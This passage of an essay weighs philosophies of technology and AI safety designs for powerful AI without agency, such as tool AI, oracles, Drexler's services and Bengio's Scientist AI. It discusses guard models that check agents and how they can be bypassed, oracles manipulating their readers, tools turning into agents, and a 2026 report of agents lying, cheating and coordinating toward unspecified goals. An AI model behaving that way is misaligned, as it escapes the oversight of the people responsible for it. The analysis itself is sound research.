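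Winner saw the same problem in artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had argued that a programmer may not fully know what an evolving program will do, and so cannot claim full responsibility or credit for it. Winner asked what would then stop such a program from doing harm. If he is right, then after an AI agent causes damage, its developer, the company that deployed it and the employee who gave it the task will each have a plausible excuse. Bryson and Higgins would answer that the law can make the agent's owner pay, as it does with dog owners. That would give the owner a reason to be careful, but it would not ensure that anyone was able to stop the agent in time.

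Winner claims much less than Ellul, who called it "vanity" to pretend that anyone could check or guide the technical world. Winner invites readers to send him lists of technical changes that people did choose, and promises to agree with them. He also accepts that markets influence what people invent. In a later essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", he turned to how particular designs favour particular groups.

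### Has the loss of control already happened?

Heystee concludes from Ellul's account that people who fear losing control of AI are wrong to place the danger in the future. Heystee mainly criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned about machines far more intelligent than people, and the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group. Heystee calls something out of control if it works against human interests or purposes and people have no obvious way to make it serve them again. Heystee argues that modern society already fits this description because it is organised for efficiency rather than for any end that people have deliberated about and chosen.

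Heystee does not call technique "rogue" because the word suggests an open conflict between people and machines, whereas in the technological society, schools and workplaces teach people to want what technique can give them. Heystee therefore thinks Bostrom and the Center are wrong to focus on a particular machine that somebody might confine or switch off, and to assume that developers are free to keep the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. Heystee accepts that a rogue AI could threaten humanity and defers to the experts on how likely that is, but worries that their warnings will convince people that humans are still in control.

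Heystee's definition requires technique to work against human purposes, but in this account people's purposes change until they no longer conflict with it. To call the result harmful, Heystee needs a standard for human interests other than what people currently want, and the article does not supply one. The two kinds of lost control also differ in whether people can recover. Freeways were among Winner's examples of technology that nobody steers, yet Seoul pulled down an elevated highway in the 2000s and uncovered the stream beneath it. That was difficult and expensive, but the highway could not act to prevent its removal, whereas Bostrom fears a machine that would.

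### Does technique act, or do people?

Ellul writes that technique demands, selects and tolerates, as though it were a person. Winner knew he might also be accused of treating technology as a person, and warned against the "linguistic hook" that lets writers give inanimate objects transitive verbs. He answered the charge with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. The creature is harmless at first, and the trouble begins when its maker runs out of the laboratory in horror and leaves it to fend for itself. Technology can likewise get out of control without having a will of its own, because its makers stop attending to it.

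Heystee says that Ellul never meant the language literally, and tries to describe people carrying out technical operations instead, but admits that this becomes impossible once the argument reaches autonomy. If nobody can state the argument's conclusion without treating technique as an agent, the conclusion probably goes further than the facts about people support.

Ellul gives a more ordinary explanation in passing, which is that people apply new techniques quickly because research is expensive and has to "pay off" in money, prestige or force, depending on the regime. He says that without these motives there would be no technique. On this account, the pressure comes from investors who want dividends and governments that want power. A bank director may adopt a scoring model she dislikes because cheaper lenders would otherwise take her customers. Even if she is right that she has no choice,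 the regulator who sets the rules for all the banks has one.

Ellul would reply that regulation is just more technique. He describes experts who wanted to stop soil erosion and found they would have to move farmers off the land and tell others what to grow. Some regulation is like that, but some protects things that have nothing to do with efficiency. German law, for example, closes most shops on Sundays. Every shop loses some trade, but the law does not ruin any of them, because their competitors are closed too.

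The personal verbs suit AI agents better, since agents do select steps and carry them out. This supports Ellul's thesis less than it might seem to, because the thesis is about all efficient methods taken together, and an agent that books flights is only one of them.

### Could any evidence count against it?

Ellul wrote that no obstacle could stop technique, and one of his examples of its unforeseen effects was the insecticide DDT. Its promoters had called it harmless to warm-blooded animals, but researchers then found that it was poisonous when dissolved in fat, and calves that drank contaminated milk developed rickets. In 1972 the United States banned almost all uses of it. Ellul could have counted even this apparent obstacle as support for his theory, because he had also written that whoever rejects a bad technique has to apply a new one, chosen for its efficiency alone, and farmers did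 switch to other insecticides. He could have counted the continued use of DDT as support too. Heidegger similarly treated even the enjoyment of a landscape as evidence for his view when he remarked on tour groups on the Rhine.

Ellul allowed that society might change direction if enough people resisted, and The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* calls it unjust and superficial to describe him as a doomsayer. The concession makes his theory more believable but harder to test, since he doesn't indicate how many people would be enough.

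Some of the claims can be proved wrong, though. Heystee expects calls to pause AI research to have little effect, and would be wrong if a developer or a government held back a profitable system for a long time. Winner's claims are easier to check because they concern the order of events. For instance, if historians had found that mortgage lenders were already planning to price risk when Freddie Mac adopted the FICO score, that case would not be one of reverse adaptation. Researchers could record the goals of hospitals or schools before they adopt AI, then compare these institutions some years later with similar ones that did not.

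### The view restated as a claim about incentives

Without verbs that treat technology as a person, the argument is roughly that people adopt a measurably better method when their income or safety depends on the measure and their rivals can adopt the method too. They then provide everything the method requires and find it hard to go back. They also focus more on aims they can measure. This version keeps most of Winner's account, and it keeps Ellul's automatism wherever competition is strong. Economists can model such pressures, and a later section describes a model of delegation to AI.

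The process is not inevitable, because the pressure behind it varies. It is intense among stock traders, who can lose money by being a fraction of a second late, and hardly exists in a village choir. It also depends on rules that governments can change and, as Feenberg argues against the substantivists, on designs that people could have made differently. Heystee's claim that society is out of control therefore has to be narrowed to the claim that in many markets no single company can afford to stop, although all of them could stop together.

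The restatement is also incomplete, because Heidegger's enframing doesn't depend on competition and Winner describes habits that spread to places where nobody is competing. He discusses the fashion for speed-reading courses, which promised more words per minute and better comprehension. Nietzsche, by contrast, advised readers to take a walk and think about what they had read. People who read slowly at home weren't losing out to competitors. In Winner's view, people who have to be fast and accurate at work come to apply the same standards to the rest of their lives. Researchers could look for this effect with AI by studying organisations that have no competitors to fear, such as public libraries or monasteries. If these organisations handed decisions to AI as readily as banks do, competition could not be the whole explanation.

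## The critical view: technology carries values, but people can choose its design

Feenberg agrees with the substantivists that a technology brings a way of life with it, but he thinks the same science could have produced different technology if other people had been in charge. Engineers can usually solve a problem in several workable ways. The people with power over the project choose one, and their priorities stay built into the equipment.

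### One kind of technology or all of it

In *Democratic Rationalization*, Feenberg argues that Heidegger and Ellul mistake the machinery the West has built in the last century or so for technology in general. He finds Heidegger's contrast between the chalice and the Rhine dam slanted, and it does depend on the choice of examples. Comparing a Roman silver mine with a modern hearing aid would suggest the opposite conclusion. Feenberg also quotes a 1949 lecture in which Heidegger called mechanised farming "in essence the same" as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. He argues that a theory that abstract can't help anyone choose between two designs.

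Thomson replies in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology* that Feenberg exaggerates Heidegger's fatalism, and Heidegger's remark about a fate that never compels supports Thomson. But Feenberg's complaint about abstraction still holds.

Feenberg challenges Ellul's idea of the one best way with the history of the bicycle, which he takes from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. In the late nineteenth century, sportsmen rode machines with a high front wheel, which were fast but unstable. People who wanted transport preferred two low wheels of equal size. The low design won and got all the later improvements, so the high-wheeler now looks like a crude early version of it, but for years the two were rivals that served different purposes. Which was more efficient depended on the purpose. Ellul could answer that low bicycles were also faster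 once they had air-filled tyres, so one design did turn out to be better for both purposes.

The assembly line shows more clearly how a design can reflect someone's interests. It sets the pace and breaks the work into simple motions, which suits managers whose workers have no stake in the firm's profits. Feenberg argues that a cooperative, whose members share the profits and discipline themselves, would not have seen the assembly line as progress and would have looked for other ways to produce more. He calls the standards that build such choices into equipment a "technical code". Once a code is established, engineers treat it as part of what the object is.

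Soviet factories looked much like American ones, which is hard to explain if owners' interests shape machines, because the two countries had different kinds of owners. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg explains that the Soviets adopted Western technology and management, and the control from above came with them. That is plausible, but it leaves him without an example of a large industrial society that took another path, so his best evidence comes from smaller cases.

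### The Minitel

In 1981 the French telephone company began giving its subscribers a free terminal called the Minitel, with a small screen and a keyboard. Feenberg recounts in *From Information to Communication* that the government wanted to bring France into the information age by giving every household access to databases. But subscribers consulted little besides the electronic phone directory. Then in 1982 hackers turned the technical-support channel of an information service called Grétel into a way for users to message each other. Grétel's operators put up little resistance, then adopted the invention and made a fortune. Other services copied it, many of them erotic. In the summer of 1985 so many people were switching between these services that the national data network crashed, cutting off banks and government agencies. By 1987 messaging accounted for 40% of domestic traffic hours,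 although only a minority of subscribers used it.

An instrumentalist could say that people just found a new use for a neutral device. Feenberg answers that earlier decisions about the system had allowed this. Newspaper publishers had fought government control of the content, so from early on anyone with a publisher's licence could connect a computer to the network and offer a service. From 1986 nobody needed the licence. Small firms then wrote new software for conversation, which asked each newcomer for a pseudonym and a short self-description. The British system Prestel, which started three years before the French one, at first allowed no outside computers and had only 76,000 subscribers after five years. The comparison is imperfect, because the British also had to buy a decoder for their televisions.

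The case is good evidence that users can change what a large system is for after its launch, but weaker evidence that a society can choose. Some hackers opened an anonymous chat channel, people enjoyed it, and the operators went along because it made money. No French assembly or public meeting decided in favour of it. *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*, a critique of Feenberg, objects that he has no ethical standard for telling which challenges from ordinary users advance democracy.

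### Bridges, tomatoes and bombs

Winner asked a narrower question in his essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (*Daedalus*, 1980), using "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority. With some technologies, people can settle who gains power by choosing one design over another. He suggested that others work only under a particular kind of authority, so the real choice is whether to have them at all.

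His most famous example of a design choice is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, who built them, supposedly kept them low so that buses could not bring poor and Black New Yorkers to the beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later cast doubt on the story by pointing out that the parkways were closed to buses anyway.

Another of Winner's examples is stronger evidence against Ellul. In the 1880s the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago factory. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he gave them up after three years. By then he had destroyed the local union by using them to replace the skilled men who had organised it. Contrary to Ellul's automatism, McCormick paid extra for the less efficient method because it gave him control.

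A design can favour one group even if nobody intended it to. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that saved growers five to seven dollars a ton. It cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the end of the 1970s. Two researchers who studied the case concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry.

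Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires a certain kind of authority is the atom bomb, which needs a strict, centralised chain of command under any government. Friedrich Engels had claimed that cotton mills, railways and ships at sea also require authority. Winner was more careful, and distinguished technologies that require a political arrangement from those merely compatible with it. Solar panels may suit local self-government, but a dictator can install them too. A requirement can also depend on the situation. A ship may need a captain and an obedient crew at sea, but only a caretaker in dock. Winner warned that people who run large systems tend to answer any appeal to justice or liberty with "that's no way to run a railroad".

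### Which kind AI agents are

An AI agent requires its user to stop approving each step. If the traveller in the Lisbon example had to confirm every search and click, she would not have delegated anything. This is a practical necessity of the kind Winner described. People can choose nearly everything else about the agent, including its spending limit, the record it keeps, who can stop it, and whether its maker takes a commission from the airline. Two companies could build agents on the same model, one ranking flights by what the customer asked for and the other by what the airlines pay. The technology therefore requires users to delegate the steps but not the ends. Winner wrote that some aspects of a system may be flexible while others are completely intractable.

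How much authority an agent needs also varies with the work. An agent that defends a computer network against fast automated attacks has to make serious decisions before anyone can review them. If a school uses an agent to draft its budget, it can wait for the governors to read the draft before acting on it.

Winner thought that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and lose it as they spend money on one version and form habits around it. That makes the early design of agents important. But Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, argue that social media algorithms, which companies constantly recalibrate, have politics in a way that Winner's examples do not capture. Winner's low bridges are hard to alter, but a company can change how its agent ranks flights in an afternoon. Companies therefore keep the freedom to redesign their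 agents for longer, but travellers don't share it.

### Convivial tools

In *Tools for Conviviality*, the social critic Illich (1973) proposed judging designs by how they affect their users' independence. He used "tool" broadly enough to include schools and hospitals. He called a tool convivial to the extent that anybody can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose of their own. One person's use must not stop others from using it, and nobody should be obliged to use it. He gave the telephone as an example because no official decides what callers say.

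Illich thought other tools begin by helping people and then make them dependent. C4SS's *The Thought of Ivan Illich* quotes his claim that an enterprise that grows too far "frustrates the end for which it was originally designed". It may then have what he called a radical monopoly, in which one type of product drives out other ways of meeting a need. In a city built for cars, for example, people can switch to another make of car but can hardly walk to work. Illich wanted a balance between tools that create demand for themselves and tools that enable people to act, rather than the abolition of everything that fails his tests.

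O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply his idea to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries. They think AI can be convivial as a tool, but not in "an agentic form that diminishes human autonomy", so societies should favour specialised systems that people use to solve particular problems. They also argue that engineers can hardly align AI with human wellbeing inside an economy that is not itself aligned with wellbeing. They would therefore turn the leading AI laboratories into non-profit bodies under collective ownership, and they see a strong case for nationalising AI development or moving it to an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

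Illich's tests do not separate tools from agents as neatly as O'Neill and colleagues suggest. SCHUFA's credit score never acts, but a person who needs a loan can't avoid it or use it for her own purposes. An agent that runs on her own computer and disputes a wrong phone bill on her instructions passes most of the tests. Agents may still be more likely to become a radical monopoly. If landlords fill every vacancy within a minute from applications that agents submit, a person will need an agent to find a flat, whether or not she wants to use one.

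### Why firms may choose badly

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel memorial prize in economics, argue that the market steers innovation in the wrong direction. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) claim that firms invest too little in AI that makes human skills more valuable. They blame the incentives of firms and developers, a widespread pro-automation ideology, and path dependence, the tendency of early choices to limit later ones. They describe five kinds of technological change and say that only one, creating new tasks for people, is certain to help workers. For example, AI that lets a beginner do an expert's job helps the beginner but lowers the market value of the expert's knowledge.

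Taxes can make a firm's interest differ from society's. In 2020 Acemoglu and two other economists estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25%, but equipment and software at only about 5%. Suppose a worker would do a job for $30,000 a year after tax, and a machine that does it equally well costs $34,000 before tax. If tax is 25% of what the firm pays for the worker and 5% of what it pays for the machine, the worker costs the firm $40,000 and the machine just under $36,000, so the firm buys the machine. But the worker would have cost society less, because the tax is only a transfer from the firm to the government.

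This argument concerns jobs rather than autonomy, since a firm can replace people with AI that never acts on its own. It still bears on whether AI can remain a mere tool, because AI that depends on workers' judgment keeps people in the organisation, such as a bank's loan officers, who can recognise a bad output and overrule it.

Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, says he does not know what pro-worker AI is and doubts that anyone does. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that the effects of technology on jobs come from millions of business decisions rather than from a federal plan. Both are good reasons not to let officials pick which AI products to support. They are weaker objections to taxing labour and software equally, because a legislature can change a tax rate without knowing which products will help workers.

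### Choosing when rivals do not

The main objection to the critical view is that competition can prevent anyone who faces it from making a choice that is possible in principle. The bank director, for example, has cheaper rivals, so it won't help her that engineers could have designed the industry's software differently.

Feenberg largely accepts this. In *Critical Constructivism* he follows Marx in saying that the market compels owners to act in a certain way or go out of business, whatever their motives. He denies only that the technology compels them. The distinction matters because a legislature can change the terms on which firms compete, but not what is physically possible.

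He illustrates this with American steamboats, whose boilers often exploded. An owner who alone paid for a safer boiler would have had higher costs than his competitors, and owners as a group protested against the expense. About 5,000 people died in steamboat accidents between the first official inquiry in 1816 and 1852, when Congress passed effective rules requiring thicker boiler walls and safety valves. The accident rate then fell sharply. Because leaving out these features had become what Feenberg calls "a crime, not a trade-off", no owner could undercut the others by doing so.

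Feenberg tells a similar story about British factory owners, who warned in 1844 that limits on the work of women and children would ruin them in competition with foreign manufacturers. The factories survived, but Feenberg compresses the history. The law passed that year only shortened children's hours, and it took decades more to get children out of the factories.

Steamboats were easier to regulate than AI in two ways. Boiler explosions were obvious, whereas a bank whose staff have stopped questioning its software may look the same as before. Congress also had authority over all the competing boats, while AI developers compete across borders. New forms of ownership don't remove that competitive pressure either. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, but four years later it set up a profit-making arm to raise the money it needed to keep up.

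## Proposals to build powerful AI without agency

A legislature that wanted powerful AI to inform people without acting on its own would need a design that works. Similarly, Congress could require thicker boiler walls because engineers already knew how to build them. AI researchers have proposed several designs for such AI. Some restrict what the system can do, and others try to build it without goals.

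### Karnofsky's tool AI

Karnofsky made his proposal in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to build a very powerful agent with goals safe for humanity. In his scheme, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, a program uses a fixed set of data to calculate which action would score best on some measure. It then either displays the result, which makes it a tool, or carries out the action, which makes it an agent.

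In his Google Maps example, the measure might be travel time, and the data might be a map with current traffic. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from such a program, because nothing in its instructions rewards it for getting a route accepted. He thought nearly all software could run this way. For example, IBM's Watson spoke its answers when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its candidate answers with their scores instead.

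Critics told Karnofsky that a good planner has to gather information, which is a kind of action. He replied that the program could work with the data it had and report which further data would help. Others expected powerful AI to come from programs that rewrite themselves, and therefore to be an agent. Karnofsky answered that engineers could run a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool.

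All this depends on Karnofsky's tentative assumption that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out, so that a programmer can separate the scoring from the action. Many programs written line by line do work this way, but developers now train neural networks instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a chess-playing network can propose a move instantly, with its planning only implicit. Its developer can still decide whether the move goes to a screen or to a robot arm. But if a network recommends business plans, nobody can look up which measure a plan scores best on.

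### Oracles

Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle, which only answers questions. The researchers he was criticising usually pictured an oracle as an agent with its own goals that could act only by answering. Nick Bostrom could not assume that an oracle would be honest, so in *Superintelligence* he suggested building several with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only when all of them agreed. He also pointed out that even an honest oracle would give great power to whoever controlled it. He thought Karnofsky's tool could be dangerous too, because a strong enough search for the best plan might find one that nobody had intended, and might begin by acquiring more computers to search with.

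"Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles" (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, supposes that an oracle would manipulate its readers whenever that raised its score, and describes two designs meant to prevent this. In the first, the operators seal a small random share of the answers before anyone reads them, and score only those. If the oracle forecasts the price of wheat each week, for example, traders might read 99 forecasts out of 100, none of which are scored. The operators keep the remaining forecast sealed until they can compare it with the actual price, so the oracle gains nothing by moving the market. In the second design, the oracle picks from a short list of answers that people wrote beforehand, which leaves hardly any room for a hidden message.

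Both designs give up some usefulness. The first forecasts what would happen if nobody read the forecast, and it works only for questions people can check later. The second can't suggest anything its users haven't already thought of.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questioned whether powerful AI had to be a single system. He observed that people mostly used AI through services with limited tasks, such as translation or image recognition. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* puts his question as "what if future AI looks a lot like current AI, but better?"

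He called his model Comprehensive AI Services because its services include developing new services. Suppose a hospital wants to translate its old case notes and no existing service can do it. One service gets the list of languages from the hospital and turns the request into a specification. Others propose designs, build a translator, test it and monitor it in use. The translator may contain a great deal of medical and historical knowledge, because that improves its translations, but its task ends when it has translated each page. The tools for building AI stay with the development services, and the translator has no access to them.

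Together, these services could eventually do whatever one general agent could do. They could also speed up AI research, because research consists of tasks too. Drexler concluded that a self-modifying general agent would add little value and be harder to test. Some of his services are agents that act within a limited task, such as driving a car. He claimed only that nobody needs a single system with broad, long-term goals.

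Somebody still has to divide up the work and combine the results. If an AI service did this for a whole company for years, the collection of services might behave like a general agent even though no single service was one. Drexler acknowledged that the conditions for avoiding this needed further study. AI development has also partly diverged from his proposal. Companies now train one large model on text about nearly everything and use it for thousands of tasks because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, learning about one field helps a system reason about others. Drexler could reply that a general model that translates a page and stops is still providing a limited service, but this reply no longer holds once someone gives the model a longer task.

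### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has made the most detailed proposal. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three properties, each a matter of degree:

- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with total paralysis has none, however clever they are.
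- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another. A chess program has it, because it favours winning. A program that only estimates the probability that a photo shows a cat does not, but it would acquire a preference if its makers counted one answer twice as heavily as the other.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act in order to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most such disasters. The paper's proposed system, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, but its only action is to state a probability, and its training is meant to leave it without goals.

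The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the observed data, and gives each theory a weight proportional to

2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true.

A theory therefore gains weight by fitting the evidence and loses half its weight for every bit of added length. The other part, an inference machine, answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights.

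Suppose patients at a clinic recovered quickly after taking a new drug. Perhaps the drug works, or perhaps the doctors gave it to healthier people. If the two theories are equally long and fit the records equally well, Scientist AI gives each half the weight. If the first gives the next patient an 80% chance of a quick recovery and the second gives her 40%, the combined estimate is 60%. Because both theories explain the data, a model trained in the ordinary way might settle on either one and output its figure with full confidence. Scientist AI could also work out which experiment would best separate the theories, such as giving the drug to patients at random. People would then run the experiment and add the result to the data.

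Much of the data would be statements people have written, which may be false. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The system would store the fact that the company said so on a certain date, and treat the product's safety as a separate question. Bengio and colleagues hope this will produce a system that estimates what is true, unlike a language model, which learns what people are likely to say.

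### Whether more computation makes it safer

Averaging over all theories exactly would take an impossible amount of computation, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate the average. The world model can generate as many training examples as the available computing power allows, much as AlphaZero generated its own chess games.

The claim that Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power rests on each well-posed question having only one correct probability, given the data and the way of weighting theories. More computation should bring the network's answer closer to that probability. An agent that learns from rewards may instead use the extra computation to find ways of earning them that its makers did not want.

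The guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited computation, and even then the network would match what its data supported, which could be false. With limited computation, it may also overlook good theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to a person with poor sight looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Researchers had so far applied these methods only to short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than those of the leading AI companies. More accuracy would also help someone design a weapon, so the claim is about accidents rather than misuse.

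### Using it to check agents

Bengio and colleagues expect some developers to build agents anyway, and propose using Scientist AI as a guard. For instance, an agent might ask to install an update on a power company's computers. The guard would estimate the probability that the update would break the safety rules under at least one plausible reading, and block it if that probability was above a limit people had set.

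Bengio and colleagues say the guard must be at least as capable as the agent. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that a filter cannot reliably stop every harmful request to a system stronger than the filter, and that if the guard matched the agent's abilities, it would be unclear why anyone needed the agent. But the agent's owner might still want it to do the work, which the guard can't do.

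German banks also used a probability with a cut-off when they relied on SCHUFA's credit scores. If an agent proposes thousands of actions an hour, nobody will review them one by one, and the guard will in effect decide on each. The guard would have no goals, and people would have chosen its rules and cut-off. It would still not be a mere tool in the full sense, because people would have left the individual decisions to it.

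### LawZero's safety argument

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched LawZero, an organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In November 2026 the magazine said researchers were still building the system, but by then LawZero had published a mathematical case for it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) analyses a design for the Predictor, the part of the system that answers questions. The paper lists requirements for a method of sorting text into claims and facts, but does not provide a finished method.

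Their central requirement is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people see its answers. Developers score it only against a fixed set of data, and they may not choose between two versions by checking which did better after release. Later events can enter the data only as ordinary observations in a later round of training.

The safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor anyway. All possible Predictors can be grouped by how far they are from the correct probabilities, and some share of each group would be dangerous even behind a guard. The chance of getting a dangerous one is at most the largest such share multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the largest share is one in a billion and training could make dangerous Predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance is at most one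 in a million.

Those figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that require many coordinated errors, and they argue that this makes the share tiny. A Predictor would have to underestimate the danger of many steps in a way that fitted a single plan, and random mistakes rarely line up like that. They also argue that training would not increase the share much, because nothing in it rewards harmful results. A sceptic can accept the theorem and still dispute this last claim. Removing the reward removes the obvious cause of dangerous Predictors, but training could still favour them by accident, and the proof assumes that this effect is limited.

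The argument also leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, malicious inputs, groups of Predictors that interact, and agents that people build on top of a Predictor.

### Answers that change what they predict

Engineers may not be able to build a system without agency, because a system's forecasts can affect the outcomes it predicts. Even if they can, the system may later gain agency.

Bengio and colleagues admit that a purely predictive system might in effect choose between possible futures when its forecasts affect the outcome. Suppose a regulator asks such a system how likely a small bank is to fail, and publishes the answer. If the system says 95%, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it says 2%, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either forecast would prove accurate, so accuracy can't determine which one to give.

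In 2025 they proposed asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer, which is close to Armstrong and O'Rorke's sealed forecasts. That usually leaves one correct answer, but the regulator may need to know what will happen once she publishes the answer. The method also fails if the imagined situation contradicts the data. The probability of Y given X is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this means dividing by zero, so no answer is more correct than any other. They would therefore have a guard reject questions with impossible or extremely unlikely premises.

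In 2026, Bengio and colleagues proposed another approach, in which the Predictor would estimate the effects of each possible announcement and a separate program would choose among the self-fulfilling forecasts, using a rule that people had written and audited. A sensible rule would pick the 2% forecast in this case. This addresses the worry about hidden influence well, because anyone can read the rule. But the published forecast would then partly reflect a policy, since whoever wrote the rule preferred that banks survive.

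Advice can also affect results by being persuasive. Drexler distinguishes between rewarding an adviser for results and rewarding it for accurate predictions. A medical adviser rewarded when its patients recover may learn to frighten them into doing their exercises. Frightening them would not increase its reward if developers instead rewarded accurate estimates of what happens to people who exercise and people who don't. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons.

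### Plans that end in an agent

Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's best advice may be to use it as an agent instead. Suppose a charity asks a planning system how to distribute the most mosquito nets with the staff and money it has. The system may be more capable than any of the staff, so the best plan could be to let it negotiate with suppliers and direct the lorries. Despite Armstrong's title, the system does not have to want anything to recommend this plan, which ranks first because it would distribute the most nets.

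A commenter replied that a tool with a finite job would do the job and stop. Armstrong answered that the tool could stop after suggesting a plan that turned it into an agent. The commenter also observed that Google Maps does not send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. This objection is stronger, because a route-finder can only return routes, not a plan to put itself in charge of the car. Armstrong's argument applies to planners that can consider any use of any resource, including themselves. It mostly does not apply to Drexler's design services, since a service that designs aircraft parts returns a drawing.

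Karnofsky would have the system display a plan's likely effects, so that the charity could see what it was agreeing to. That works for a short plan, but in a long one the change might be a side effect of many reasonable steps. Armstrong also noted that a plan could turn the system into an agent indirectly, by arranging for people to consult it constantly and always follow its advice. Bengio and colleagues accept that asking for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents, even in a system that never learned from rewards. They propose having a second copy of Scientist AI check each plan's consequences.

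The charity might also understand the plan and agree to it, because an agent really would distribute more nets. The tool would then have worked as its designers intended, and the charity would still have decided to stop using it as a tool.

### Goals that come from training

A system may also acquire goals that nobody gave it. The people who wrote a language model's training text had goals, and a model that learns to continue their sentences may also imitate their flattery or their wish to stay alive. Rewarding an agent for success can also teach it the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio wrote in September 2026 that agents in that year's incidents had coordinated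 towards goals nobody had specified.

This affects tools as well as agents. If a company restricted such a model to displaying advice, the advice could still serve a goal the model had picked up in training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had argued that even a system that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, such as which information to look for. Karnofsky found this argument vague and replied that existing software worked without such goals. His reply was fair for Google Maps but is weaker for systems whose developers can't read their workings.

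Bengio and colleagues would avoid imitation by recording statements as claims, and avoid rewards for success by training on fixed data. Each question would go to a fresh copy of the system with no memory of earlier questions, which makes it hard to pursue a long plan. They also expect the weighting of theories to disfavor hidden agendas, because a theory with ten extra bits of instructions for an agent would start with 1/1,024 of the weight of the same theory without them. Any computation the network used for plotting would also leave less for accurate answers.

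A system that predicts what chess players and companies will do must already be able to work out plans, which weakens the argument from length. Only using that ability for its own ends would add length, and nobody knows how few bits that would take. Bengio and colleagues say this needs more research. Their 2026 paper proposes making the system explain its answers in ordinary sentences and checking whether the explanations are consistent. They concede that the system might still hold beliefs it could not put into words.

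Another weakness of their short-term plan is that it adapts an existing language model to serve as the guard, so the guard could inherit the tendencies that training from scratch is supposed to avoid.

### A loop of a few lines

Turning an answerer into an agent takes very little programming. A short program prompts a model with a goal and the question of what a capable assistant would do next, carries out the action in the answer, adds the result to the prompt and repeats. For the trip to Lisbon, the model might first answer that the assistant would search for flights. The program runs the search and sends back the results, the model names a flight, and the program pays for it. The model only answers questions throughout, and the goal and the memory are in the text that the program keeps sending it.

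This happened quickly with language models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about two weeks later a developer published Auto-GPT, a free program that ran the model in such a loop. It often repeated itself or got stuck. Companies later produced much better agents by training models to act, so the loop alone was not enough for good results. The need for that training offers little reassurance about Scientist AI, which would be useful because it could accurately predict what a skilled person would do and what would follow.

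Bengio and colleagues themselves describe this conversion and say that a user might even do it by accident. They propose that another copy of the system screen questions and answers for danger, but add that technical solutions can't deal with the risk without laws and treaties. LawZero's design includes its own version of the loop, in which they would put any agency the system needs into separate code that people can inspect and have the Predictor check the actions. Someone could then read the agent's goal and change it, which isn't possible when the goal is somewhere in a network's billions of numbers.

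If the Predictor runs on its maker's computers, the maker can refuse dangerous questions and notice when a customer sends thousands of them. If the maker publishes the network, or someone steals it, anyone with a copy can run the Predictor without the guard. Ordinary commercial decisions could also undo the design. For example, a company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would be selecting for the effects of the answers, which LawZero's training rule forbids.

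Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to gain power over their rivals. He thought they would have to ignore the conventional wisdom that it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act without being very sure it will help. He reasoned that people that reckless would not use a theory of safe goals either, so he recommended security measures to stop them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has since proposed legal limits on AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. But the conventional wisdom Karnofsky relied on did not last. AI companies now sell agents openly, and many of the businesses that buy them are neither reckless nor trying to gain power over anyone.

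## The argument that competition favours AI agents

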